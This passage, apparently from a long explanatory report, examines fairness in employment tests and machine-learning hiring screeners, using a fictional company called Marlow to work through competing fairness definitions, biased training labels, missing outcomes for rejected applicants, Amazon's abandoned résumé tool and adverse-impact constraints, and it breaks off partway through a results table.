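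| Definition of a fair test | Allowed score gap | Minority pass rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance at the same score (Cleary) | .245 ÷ .31 = .79 | 21% | .43 |
| Equal ratio of people selected to people who would succeed (Thorndike) | .245 | 40% | .81 |
| Equal scores at the same performance | .245 × .31 = .076 | 47% | .94 |
| Equal average scores | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |

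Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions can both hold only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Under Cleary's definition, a less accurate test can have a larger gap in pass rates, yet the less accurate screener in the earlier example had a better adverse impact ratio. That screener fit a different definition, which requires equal scores at the same performance. It made mistakes at the same rate about equally capable men and women, so its mistakes narrowed the gap. Whether inaccuracy helps or hurts a group therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the screener makes.

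Poor prediction can also hurt a group when an employer fits a separate line for it, as ACT, an organisation that develops admissions tests, explains in a research report. Say a group's performance averages 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer requires a predicted performance of at least 68. An applicant who scores two standard deviations above the group's average on the test gets a prediction of 70 if the validity is .50 but only 65 if it is .25. In the National Academies' studies, the average validity was .19 for nonminority workers and .12 for Black workers.

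Because able people can fail a weak test, the committee endorsed score adjustments in its *Conclusions and Recommendations* that would give able minority and majority applicants roughly equal chances of referral. One option was to rank applicants by percentile within their own racial or ethnic group, as the Employment Service's referral system already did. Congress banned such adjustments by race, sex and several other characteristics in 1991.

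Psychologists never agreed on a definition of a fair test. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that this line of research largely stopped after 1976, partly because researchers recognised that the definitions expressed different values and that they couldn't choose between them mathematically. A company that wants the strongest workforce for its money has reason to prefer Cleary's definition, but a capable applicant whom the test rejects has reason to prefer one that compares capable people's chances of selection across groups.

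### How much accuracy does it cost to narrow the gap?

In 2022 Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of cognitive tests from .51 to .31. For decades, employers had thought they had to choose between accurate selection and a diverse workforce, because these tests appeared to be among the best predictors of job performance and also had the largest score gaps between Black and White applicants.

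Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers overcorrected for range restriction. The correction factors came mostly from studies that tested applicants before hiring them, in which range restriction can be severe. But about 80% of validity studies test existing employees, who were usually hired by other means, so there is less restriction to correct. Applying the large correction to all the studies made the tests look more accurate than they were.

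The table gives Sackett and colleagues' estimates of the score gaps for several selection methods, and the ratios those gaps would produce if each method were used alone.

| Method | Validity | Black–White score gap (d) | Ratio if 50% of White applicants pass | Ratio if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .23 | .82 | .65 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | .54 | .59 | .34 |
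| Empirically scored life-history questionnaire | .38 | .33 | .74 | .54 |
| Work sample | .33 | .67 | .50 | .25 |
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | .79 | .43 | .19 |
| Integrity test | .31 | .10 | .92 | .84 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | .32 | .75 | .55 |

Some of the score gaps come from data on employees or mixed samples, so the gaps among applicants might differ. The validities also vary across workplaces, and the middle 80% of estimates for structured interviews run from .18 to .66.

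Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, have the highest average validity in the table and one of the smallest gaps. Employers also commonly combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues compared the best combination of six with the same combination minus the cognitive test. Dropping the test narrowed the gap but, under the old estimates, greatly reduced validity, from .66 to .46. Under the new estimates, validity fell only from .61 to .56.

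In *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, Berry and colleagues (2024) conclude that leaving out cognitive tests substantially reduces adverse impact, usually with little or no loss of validity. But they think that reaching an adverse impact ratio of .80 still requires giving up some validity (though less than researchers used to believe), because other selection methods have score gaps too.

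Other psychologists dispute the lower estimates. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that the case for them is mainly conceptual and needs more empirical evidence. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that validity depends on how researchers measure performance. In US Army data, cognitive ability correlated .15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but .65 with soldiers' general proficiency, after correction for range restriction. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) continue the argument in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

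*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the corrected validity for overall job performance still lower, at .22, in studies from this century. Sackett and colleagues say one possible reason is that the older studies mostly covered manufacturing, while jobs today involve more teamwork. Validity could still be much higher for a job that depends on technical skill. Marlow needs to know how well a test predicts telephone work, which it could check with its own records.

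### What carries over to machine learning?

The pass-rate calculation applies to a hiring model as well as to a test, as long as the scores roughly follow bell curves. If a language model gives most applicants a 7 or an 8 out of 10, its scores don't follow bell curves, and Marlow would have to count passes directly. Cleary's test also applies to a hiring model, however complicated the model's formula, because the test uses only people's scores, group and later performance.

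Many fairness measures in machine learning repeat definitions from the testing debate. In 1973, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, the psychologist Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same criterion in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". The definitions conflict in machine learning as they did in testing, so Marlow can't resolve the conflict by replacing a test with a more sophisticated model.

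The life-history questionnaire is probably the closest traditional equivalent of a hiring model. Its designers weight each answer by how well it predicted performance in past data, much as a training algorithm does. It is one of the more valid methods in the table, but its score gap would produce selection rates that fail the four-fifths rule at both cut-offs.

Psychologists can also estimate the gap for a new predictor in advance. *The relationship between cognitive-ability saturation and subgroup mean differences* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2017) compared many predictors and found larger gaps on those more closely related to cognitive ability. The correlation between the strength of that relationship and the size of the gap was .84 for Black–White gaps and .95 for Hispanic–White gaps. If Marlow's model gave higher scores for elaborate vocabulary in interview answers, and vocabulary was closely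 related to cognitive ability, Marlow should expect a gap even with representative data.

The particular numbers don't carry over to newer methods, such as automatically scored video interviews. Sackett and colleagues note that researchers don't yet have enough evidence on the validity of these methods. Structured interviews have a validity of .42 when trained people judge the answers, but that doesn't show that software scoring the same answers would do as well.

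Unlike a fixed test, a model can also adjust its predictions to reflect a performance gap. Suppose Marlow's reasoning test overpredicts the performance of older applicants, and Marlow feeds the scores into a model along with each résumé. Accurate labels will show that older employees resolve fewer calls than their test scores suggest. The trainer can reduce the model's errors by giving a negative weight to anything that indicates older age, such as an early graduation date. This removes some of the overprediction but widens the gap in scores, and it penalises older applicants who would have performed as well as the test predicted.

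More representative data can have a similar effect. In the National Academies' 72 studies, the intercept for nonminority workers was typically about .24 standard deviations too high for Black workers. The common line, fitted to samples in which about a third of the workers were Black, was only .13 too high for a Black worker with an average score. Including Black workers therefore lowered their predicted performance and made the predictions more accurate. An employer that passed the top half of test takers would have chosen the same people with either line, but one with a fixed minimum for predicted performance would have passed fewer Black applicants after making its data more representative.

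## What if the labels record biased judgements or leave out rejected applicants?

Suppose Marlow's training file has 7,000 majority and 3,000 minority applicants, the same mix as its applicant pool, and half of each group is qualified. Past recruiters passed 80% of the qualified majority applicants, 60% of the qualified minority applicants and no unqualified applicants. The labels show 2,800 passes among the majority (40%) and 900 among the minority (30%), although the groups are equally qualified.

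Marlow finds another 3,000 minority applicants whom the same recruiters assessed. The file now has 6,000 minority applicants, of whom 1,800 passed, so the pass rate is still 30%. The extra records only help the model estimate the recruiters' bias more precisely.

How much of this bias reaches new applicants depends on how much the predictors reveal about each person's group. Suppose the résumés in the original file show perfectly who is qualified. If they also reveal each person's group, the model gives qualified majority applicants an 80% chance of passing and qualified minority applicants 60%. If nothing reveals the group, every qualified applicant gets the same score, (2,800 + 900) ÷ 5,000 = 74%. Real résumés fall between these two cases. For example, if 40% of minority applicants and 2% of majority applicants list a particular language, qualified people who list it score 62% and other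 qualified people score 76%.

| What the résumés reveal about group | Average score, qualified majority | Average score, qualified minority | Qualified majority passed at a cut-off of 70% | Qualified minority passed at a cut-off of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| A language | 76% | 70% | 98% | 60% |
| Nothing | 74% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Hiding applicants' group from the model shrinks the gap in scores from 20 points to about 5 if one proxy for the group remains, and to zero if none does. With a cut-off of 50%, all three models would pass every qualified applicant, but with a cut-off of 70%, the model given the group would reject far more of them than the recruiters did.

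*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2023) treats missing people and discriminatory labels as separate faults. If a group is under-sampled, developers can correct the mix of people by reweighting the data. Discrimination by recruiters distorts the relationship between people's details and their labels, even when every group is correctly represented.

For the second fault, Grabowicz and colleagues propose training the model with group membership as a predictor, then averaging over the groups when scoring applicants. At Marlow, every qualified applicant would score 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. The model would give the language no weight, because group membership already explains why people who list it failed more often. Marlow would need to know the ethnicity of past applicants but not of new ones. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that their method minimises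 error on fair data when the discrimination adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but many recruiters discriminate in more complicated ways.

### Recovering the true labels

A model can sometimes learn the right rule from wrong labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a case in which the majority's labels are correct but some good minority applicants are labelled "bad". If 80 of 100 minority applicants with strong résumés would be good agents, but recruiters rejected half of those 80, then 40 of the 100 will be labelled good and 60 bad. A model that minimises errors on these labels will reject all 100.

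Blum and Stangl add equality of opportunity as a constraint, so the model must pass the same share of the people labelled "good" in each group. The constraint works even though developers check it against the biased labels, because the recruiters' mistakes were random and the 40 applicants who kept their "good" label therefore resemble the 80 who deserved it. Under the constraint, a model that rejected every minority applicant would also have to reject every majority applicant, and would make far too many errors.

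They prove that, with unlimited data, this training finds the best possible screener under certain conditions. It is enough, for example, that the minority makes up at most a third of applicants and that the best possible screener is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. The result then holds whatever share of the good minority applicants recruiters mislabelled, as long as they didn't mislabel all of them.

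The proof depends on strong assumptions. The same share of each group must be good applicants, and the best screener must be equally accurate for both groups. The model must be able to use a separate formula for each group, which could be illegal in hiring. The mislabelling must be random among good minority applicants. If Marlow's recruiters were hardest on people with foreign degrees, the good minority applicants who kept their "good" label would no longer resemble those who lost it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate model of the chosen type is fair and robust.

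Blum and Stangl also show why reweighting can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are mislabelled. Suppose 200 of 800 minority applicants are good. The company kept the records of all 200 but only a third of the other 600, and recruiters mislabelled half of the good applicants. The file then has 400 minority records, 100 of them labelled "good". That 25% matches the true rate, so a developer who compares the groups' pass rates sees nothing to correct, even though half of the good applicants are labelled "bad".

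Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, make a different assumption about how labels go wrong. They suppose that true labels exist and satisfy some fairness rule, such as equal pass rates. The people who assigned the recorded labels were trying to be accurate, so these labels are as close to the true ones as their degree of bias allows. Measuring closeness by a standard quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives

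true chance of each label ∝ recorded chance × exp(λ × c)

where c expresses the fairness rule and λ the amount of bias. It follows that developers can train on the true labels, in effect, by giving the records suitable weights. They find λ by trial: they train a model, measure how far it breaks the fairness rule, adjust the weights and train again.

At Marlow, recruiters passed 80% of qualified majority applicants and 60% of qualified minority applicants, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If each minority pass counts 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67 times as much as a minority rejection, the model gives qualified minority applicants an 80% chance of passing too. Unqualified applicants still have no chance. This weighting treats minority applicants as recruiters treated majority applicants, but it doesn't correct the wrongful rejection of 20% of qualified majority applicants.

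Jiang and Nachum tested the method on handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Training on these labels gave 88.2% accuracy, their weights raised it to 96.2%, and training on the true labels gave 97.9%. They could calculate these weights because they knew that a tenth of the digits really were 2s. Marlow doesn't know what share of each group is qualified. If it assumes the shares are equal and they aren't, the weights will introduce a new error.

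### Evidence of bias in recruiters' decisions and supervisors' ratings

Field experiments give the clearest evidence of bias among recruiters. Researchers send employers applications that are alike except for a sign of group membership, so differences in qualifications can't explain a difference in replies. In well-known studies that Fabris and colleagues summarise, employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants. Numerous matched-pair experiments have found discrimination against women and non-white applicants, and some suggest that disabled and older people are also at risk. Most such experiments found that women did worse in male-dominated occupations and men did worse in female-dominated ones.

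Recruiters may also read some applications less carefully. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites an Eastern European study in which hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. None of these experiments measures how biased Marlow's own recruiters are, but a company that uses past decisions as labels has good reason to check.

The evidence on supervisors' ratings is more mixed. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, combined 74 studies in which white people rated 17,159 employees and 14 in which Black people rated 2,428. The corrected correlation between an employee's race and rating was .183 for white raters and −.220 for Black raters, so raters of each race tended to rate employees of their own race higher. The effect was more likely in real workplaces where Black employees were a small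 minority. Fabris and colleagues point out that if managers get on better with people like themselves, minority employees may receive lower ratings because few managers come from minorities. Unless raters of both races judged the same employees, part of the difference could also reflect differences in performance between the employees each group rated.

Comparing supervisors' ratings with more objective measures of performance should help show whether the ratings are biased, but reviews of the evidence disagree. *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, a meta-analysis, found that White employees scored .284 standard deviations higher than non-White employees on supervisors' ratings but almost the same on objective results (a difference of −.009). A model trained on such ratings would learn a gap that doesn't appear in the objective results. *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*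 (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) found instead that Black–White gaps on objective measures were similar to those on ratings, or larger. It used substantially more data than earlier analyses and compared measures within narrower kinds of performance, so its result probably deserves more weight for Black and White employees. That result suggests that prejudice doesn't explain most of the gap in ratings, though unequal treatment at work can lower objective results too.

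*The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* combined 25 studies and found that ratings were more closely related to measured work performance for Black employees than for White ones. This is some evidence that ratings aren't meaningless for Black employees, but it doesn't rule out a constant penalty. If a supervisor took seven points off every minority employee's rating, the ranking and the correlation within that group would stay the same.

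### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring model is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

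By 2015, the company had realised that the tool didn't rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral to these terms, but the people Dastin spoke to said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The tool also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

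Dastin attributes the bias to the training data, ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. Dastin doesn't say what the labels were, so the case doesn't prove that unrepresentative data cause discrimination, though people often cite it as proof. If the models scored candidates by their resemblance to past applicants, the shortage of women could by itself explain the penalty, and balanced data might have removed it. If the models learned from Amazon's hiring decisions, "women's" may have counted against candidates for the same reason "netball" did at Marlow, and adding more women judged by the same recruiters might not remove the penalty.

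Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down, according to Dastin's sources. They also said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

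Marlow could avoid relying on its recruiters' decisions by using job performance as the label, but then it could train only on people it had hired. Li and colleagues studied a large US company that hired about 0.6% of its applicants. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data, only 296 had a performance rating.

Surprisingly, training only on hired people can reverse the recruiters' bias. Consider applicants whose résumés look identical. In both groups, their ability ranges evenly from 40 to 80, and anyone above 65 will be a good agent. Marlow's recruiters judge ability correctly in a phone call but keep no record of it. They hire majority applicants above 60 and minority applicants only above 70. Marlow could train a model that knows each applicant's group in three ways:

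| Label | Records used | Prediction for majority | Prediction for minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed well | Hired people only | 75% | 100% |
| Hired | All applicants | 50% | 25% |
| Hired and performed well | All applicants, with rejected people counted as failures | 37.5% | 25% |
| *True share who would perform well* | | *37.5%* | *37.5%* |

In the first row, every minority employee is good because recruiters held minority applicants to such a high standard. The model therefore overrates all applicants, but minority applicants most. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls this bias reversal and proves that the more biased the recruiters were against a group, the more the model favours it. With either of the other labels, the model inherits the bias. A company that counts rejected applicants as failures so that its data cover everyone therefore reintroduces the discrimination.

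Rambachan and Roth's result requires that recruiters know something useful that isn't in the data, that biased recruiters hold minority applicants to a higher bar, and that the company measures performance without bias. If supervisors mark minority employees down, their ratings and the recruiters' higher bar distort the model in opposite directions, and Marlow can't tell from the file which effect is larger. Removing group membership from the predictors can also change the direction of the effect, depending on what the other predictors reveal. The theory held up in a simulation with New York police searches, where Rambachan and Roth varied the bias against African Americans in decisions about whom to search. As that bias increased, a model trained on search results rated fewer African Americans as high-risk, while a model trained on search decisions rated more of them as high-risk.

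### Interviewing people to learn about them

A company can also collect some of the missing outcomes. Li and colleagues tested this idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters had rejected 95% of the applicants based on their résumés alone, and a tenth of the interviews had led to a hire. The researchers trained models on the applicants whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The label was whether the company hired them. They then applied the models to applicants from January 2018 to April 2019.

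An ordinary model picks the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploration model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. Another has a predicted chance of 10% with an uncertainty of 5 points, because the data include few people like her. The ordinary model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploration model scores them at 15.9% and 19.8% and selects the second. The result of her interview then goes into the training data, which makes the next prediction for someone like her less uncertain.

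Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The last column of the table shows their interview rate divided by everyone else's, calculated from the shares Li and colleagues report.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviews leading to a hire | Ratio of interview rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 27% | 2.1 |
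| Exploration model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14.1% | slightly under 27% | 1.1 |

Both kinds of model found far more people whom the company would hire than the recruiters did, but the ordinary model chose less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interview as the recruiters did. The exploration model, which used race as a predictor, chose everyone else at less than half the Black and Hispanic rate, which fails the four-fifths rule in the other direction. The version without race, ethnicity or gender chose these two groups at nearly equal rates, but it chose White applicants at only about 0.73 times the Asian rate.

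Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary model with a quota that made its interview choices match the applicant pool. Only about 10% of the interviews it chose would have led to a hire. They think the quota did badly because it had to be met for every 100 applicants, so the model had to take minority candidates on a fixed schedule instead of when strong ones applied.

The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' chances from similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't show. The researchers could test for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had useful information missing from the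 data, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. This suggests that the distortion Rambachan and Roth describe was small at this stage, where recruiters saw little more than the résumé.

A bigger limitation is that the label, being hired, depends on the judgement of interviewers and managers, who may be biased too. Performance ratings gave no sign that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better workers, but the ratings covered only a small, selected group. The study was also retrospective, so the exploration model could learn only from people the company had interviewed. The share of Black and Hispanic candidates it selected didn't fall over the 16 months, though it would have if their interview results had been disappointing. In simulations where the quality of Black applicants rose, the exploration model detected the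 change much sooner than the ordinary model, which selected too few of them for interviews.

### Could Article 10 reach these faults?

Article 10's wording on errors covers biased rejections only if the label is meant to show who is qualified. In that case, 600 of Marlow's 1,500 qualified minority applicants and 700 of its 3,500 qualified majority applicants are mislabelled. A provider could therefore make its data appear to have fewer errors by describing the label as a record of recruiters' decisions. The duty in point (f) to look for bias would still apply, and it is a firmer basis for dealing with biased labels.

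The requirement that data be complete is harder to apply to missing outcomes. A file of performance ratings can be complete for employees and still lack outcomes for nearly all applicants. Article 10 also requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them, and point (f) mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. A screener that chooses next year's employees and then learns from them is such a system. But the data need be complete only as far as possible, and this duty is hard to read as requiring Marlow to hire people it had rejected.

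Marlow can't detect either fault from the training file alone. Blum and Stangl's example with 25% in both groups shows that comparing pass rates is not enough. Marlow could instead run a small field experiment on its own recruiters. It would randomly put majority names on half of 200 résumés from qualified people and minority names on the other half, then mix them in with real applications. If the pass rates were 80% and 60%, the expected gap would be 20 points, more than three times its standard error of about 6, so Marlow would very probably notice it. For ratings, it could compare supervisors' scores for employees with the calls those employees resolved.

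To learn about missing outcomes, Marlow would have to hire some of the applicants it had rejected. In the phone call example, a sixth of the rejected minority applicants would have been good agents (those with an ability between 65 and 70), but none of the rejected majority applicants would have been. If Marlow hired 60 rejected applicants from each group for a trial period, it could expect to find about ten good agents in the minority group and none in the majority group.

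## Does the choice of what to predict and optimise matter more than the sample?

Marlow's developers can build very different screeners from records of the same people. Suppose they take 2,000 past employees, 500 from each of four groups, and have four possible labels. Three come from personnel files. For the fourth, recruiters reread the original applications and decide whether they would pass each one today. The averages (all invented) are:

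| | Recruiters would pass | Months stayed | Supervisor's rating | Calls resolved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 30 | **80%** | 10 | 70 | 38 |
| Women under 30 | 60% | 13 | 68 | **42** |
| Men over 50 | 65% | 22 | **75** | 36 |
| Women over 50 | 50% | **27** | 67 | 39 |

A different group ranks highest under each label, although the sample is perfectly balanced and never changes. Leaving age and sex out of the predictors would only partly help, because graduation dates and other proxies reveal them.

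The reasons for the gaps differ too. Recruiters' decisions and supervisors' ratings may reflect prejudice. Younger staff may leave sooner because they go to university or find better jobs, but length of stay also depends on how Marlow treats people. If a supervisor drives minority staff away, the model would learn to predict short stays for minority applicants. A count of resolved calls will underrate older workers if Marlow sends its hardest complaints to experienced staff, even though it looks like the fairest measure. If Marlow cares about the total number of calls an employee resolves before leaving, women over 50 score far higher than other groups.

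The best-known case of a wrong target is a US health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated their needs.

### Separating the target from the sample

Kleinberg and colleagues call algorithms "exceedingly sensitive" to the choice of outcome to predict. In their account, a gap in selection rates could come from that choice, the predictors, the training sample, a training algorithm that failed to find the best formula, or a real difference between the groups, such as one caused by unequal schooling. It is easy to rerun an algorithm's decision with one of these changed, which nobody can do with a human recruiter's, provided the company has kept the data and the code. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies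 to keep both.

Marlow could run this test itself. Say it trains four screeners and finds these adverse impact ratios for women:

| | Label: recruiters' decisions | Label: calls resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records, mostly men | .60 | .78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | .62 | .85 |

In this invented case, changing the label has a much larger effect than changing the sample. The sample's effect also depends on the label. Using equal numbers of women and men adds .02 when the label is the recruiters' decisions and .07 when it is resolved calls, because extra records of women are more useful when the label describes them accurately. Another company might find that the sample matters more. If it had records of only 16 women, it could learn little about women from any of the four labels.

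### Two studies of real applicants

Li and colleagues come closest to making this comparison with real data. Besides the models that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, they built one that predicted whom the recruiters would interview. When the ordinary hiring model and the recruiter model each picked their top quarter of the applicants the company had interviewed, only 13% of the selected applicants were on both lists. The company had hired 18% of those picked only by the hiring model and 7% of those picked only by the recruiter model.

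Recruiters' decisions were nevertheless easier to predict than who would be hired after an interview. The model that imitated recruiters ranked an interviewed applicant above one who wasn't interviewed 77% of the time, while the hiring model ranked a hired applicant above an unsuccessful interviewee 64% of the time. A developer who chose the label that was easiest to predict would therefore have chosen recruiters' decisions and selected worse candidates.

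Changing the target didn't help every group. The ordinary hiring model would have raised women's share of interviews from 34% to 41% but cut the share going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half. Training on job offers instead of hires, which leaves out the applicant's decision to accept, gave similar results.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment with a more encouraging outcome at another large company. The company trained a model to screen résumés for software engineering jobs, using whether past applicants had received a job offer as the label. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Each of the 800 was then randomly assigned either to get an interview automatically or to go through the usual human screening. Neither candidates nor interviewers knew about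 the experiment.

The model approved some candidates whom the recruiters would have rejected, and about 37% of them passed their interviews. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the recruiters liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. The gains came from less traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities and people without referrals or degrees from elite colleges.

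This is surprising, because the label counted everyone the recruiters had rejected as a failure, which usually carries their bias into the model. Cowgill explains it by the recruiters' inconsistency. Suppose they repeatedly choose between a candidate with a referral, who has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and one without, who has a 60% chance. They prefer referrals and pick the weaker candidate 60% of the time. The shares of each type that end up with an offer are

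with a referral: 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%

without a referral: 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%

A model trained on offers will rank the candidate without a referral higher, correcting the recruiters' mistake, whereas a model trained on the recruiters' choices would reproduce it, because they picked the candidate with a referral 60% of the time. But if they had done so 80% of the time, the shares with an offer would be 24% for the candidate with a referral and 12% for the one without, and the model trained on offers would reproduce the mistake too. Training on offers therefore helps only when recruiters have acted against their own preferences often enough. If interviewers are also strongly biased when they judge candidates, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will remove the bias.

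The experiment can't show what a fully automatic screener would do, because it only added interviews and took none away from the roughly 39,000 applicants whom the model scored below 10%. The paper is also an unfinished draft, with placeholders for some results. Still, random assignment makes the experiment unusually strong evidence that a model trained on past hiring can find good candidates whom recruiters overlook.

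Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights alone. A model that takes points off for inexperience can still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalised inexperience more than the model does.

### Adding a limit on adverse impact

Developers can also keep the label and change the objective. They might set the trainer to find the formula that best predicts performance, but penalise any formula whose adverse impact ratio falls below .80. The trainer needs data on each past applicant's group to calculate the penalty, but the finished screener doesn't use group membership.

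The first of the three studies by Zhang and colleagues examines what such a limit does to the scores. They begin by assuming away every problem with the sample: the training data are plentiful and come from the same population as the applicants, and the type of formula is flexible enough to fit any pattern. A plain model then has a simple target:

score = expected performance, given the résumé

With a limit on adverse impact, the target becomes

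score = expected performance + λ × chance of belonging to the minority, given the résumé

Here λ grows as the limit gets stricter. The second term appears because each minority applicant selected helps to meet the limit. The screener can't observe minority status, so the best it can do is give each résumé a bonus proportional to the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority. Zhang and colleagues prove that ranking applicants by this score gives the highest average performance possible for a given ratio.

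Suppose that 300 people apply to Marlow for 150 interviews, and that all the model knows about them is their previous job. With λ set at 10 points, the scores are:

| Previous job | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Expected performance | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80 | 20 | 75 | 75 + 10 × 0.2 = 77 |
| Banking | 45 | 5 | 74 | 74 + 10 × 0.1 = 75 |
| Hotels | 25 | 25 | 72 | 72 + 10 × 0.5 = 77 |
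| None | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 + 10 × 0.5 = 65 |

Using the plain model, Marlow interviews the people from sales and banking, who include 125 of the 200 majority applicants and 25 of the 100 minority applicants. The minority selection rate is therefore .40 times the majority rate. With the bonus, Marlow interviews the people from sales and hotels instead. The ratio rises to .86, and the average expected performance of those interviewed falls only from 74.7 to 74.0.

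However, the five minority applicants from banking lose their interviews to hotel workers who would have done worse at the job. The bank workers' résumés get almost no bonus because most people in banking belong to the majority. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a minority group performs less well on average, its members who "look like" the majority may be among its strongest candidates.

The scores also acquire predictive bias. Among applicants who score 77, the majority members mostly come from sales and will perform at 74.3 on average. More than half of the minority members come from hotels, and their average performance will be 73.3. The plain scores had no such difference, because in this example people with the same previous job perform equally well whatever their group.

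A second argument doesn't depend on the details of the formula. Suppose the limit is so strict that both groups must have the same average score, say 68, while average performance is 70 in the majority and 66 in the minority. A group's regression line passes through the point defined by its average score and average performance. At a score of 68, the majority's line therefore predicts 70 and the minority's predicts 66, so a single line for everybody must overpredict the minority's performance.

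There are two exceptions, where the limit has no practical effect. If the résumé reveals nothing about an applicant's group, everyone gets the same bonus and the ranking doesn't change. If the plain model already meets the limit, λ is zero.

Zhang and colleagues checked this with simulated applicants who had scores on five standard selection methods, including a cognitive test and a structured interview. Across 4,320 runs, they varied the learning algorithm, the share of applicants selected, the size of the training file, the gaps between groups and the strictness of the limit. Cleary's test detected statistically significant predictive bias in 90% of the runs, nearly always as a difference in intercept. On average, the scores overpredicted the performance of minority applicants. Stricter limits and lower selection rates tended to increase the bias. Increasing the training file from 1,000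 to 5,000 records made no appreciable difference, as expected if the bias comes from the objective.

The limit also made predictions less accurate. In one set of simulations, raising the required ratio from .3 to .7 lowered validity from .48 to .37. Minority applicants gained places overall, but at .7 the model with the limit rejected over 20% of the minority applicants whom the plain model would have selected.

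The case study used pre-employment tests for entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where the two groups' performance differed by only .11 standard deviations. Predictive bias was still common, though smaller. Differences in slope were more pronounced than in the simulations, probably because the algorithms were poor at predicting which group the strongest candidates belonged to.

All of this assumes that recorded performance is accurate. If Marlow's supervisors underrate minority employees, a bonus for minority applicants may bring the scores closer to how well applicants would actually perform. Cleary's test would then wrongly indicate a bias against the majority, because it relies on the supervisors' ratings.

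### A vendor's test of the same idea

Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) present a penalty of this kind as a success in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*. All five worked at HireVue, which sells video interview software, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They used recorded interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one organisation. The organisation had hired 13,518 of them and later rated those hires on a single question about their teaching quality. The model predicted that rating from 16,285 predictors, nearly all of which recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word.

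Their trainer minimised the sum of three parts:

total cost = prediction error + α × size of the weights + β × group differences

The middle part is a common safeguard against fitting quirks of the training data. The last part is the sum of the squared differences between each group's average score and the overall average, for groups defined by ethnicity, sex and age. A larger β puts more weight on bringing the averages together. The table gives the results on applicants held back from training. The ratios follow from the score gaps if each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width.

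| β | Validity | Black–White score gap (d) | Ratio if 50% of White applicants pass | Ratio if 10% pass | Overprediction for Black employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .556 | .62 | .54 | .29 | .13 |
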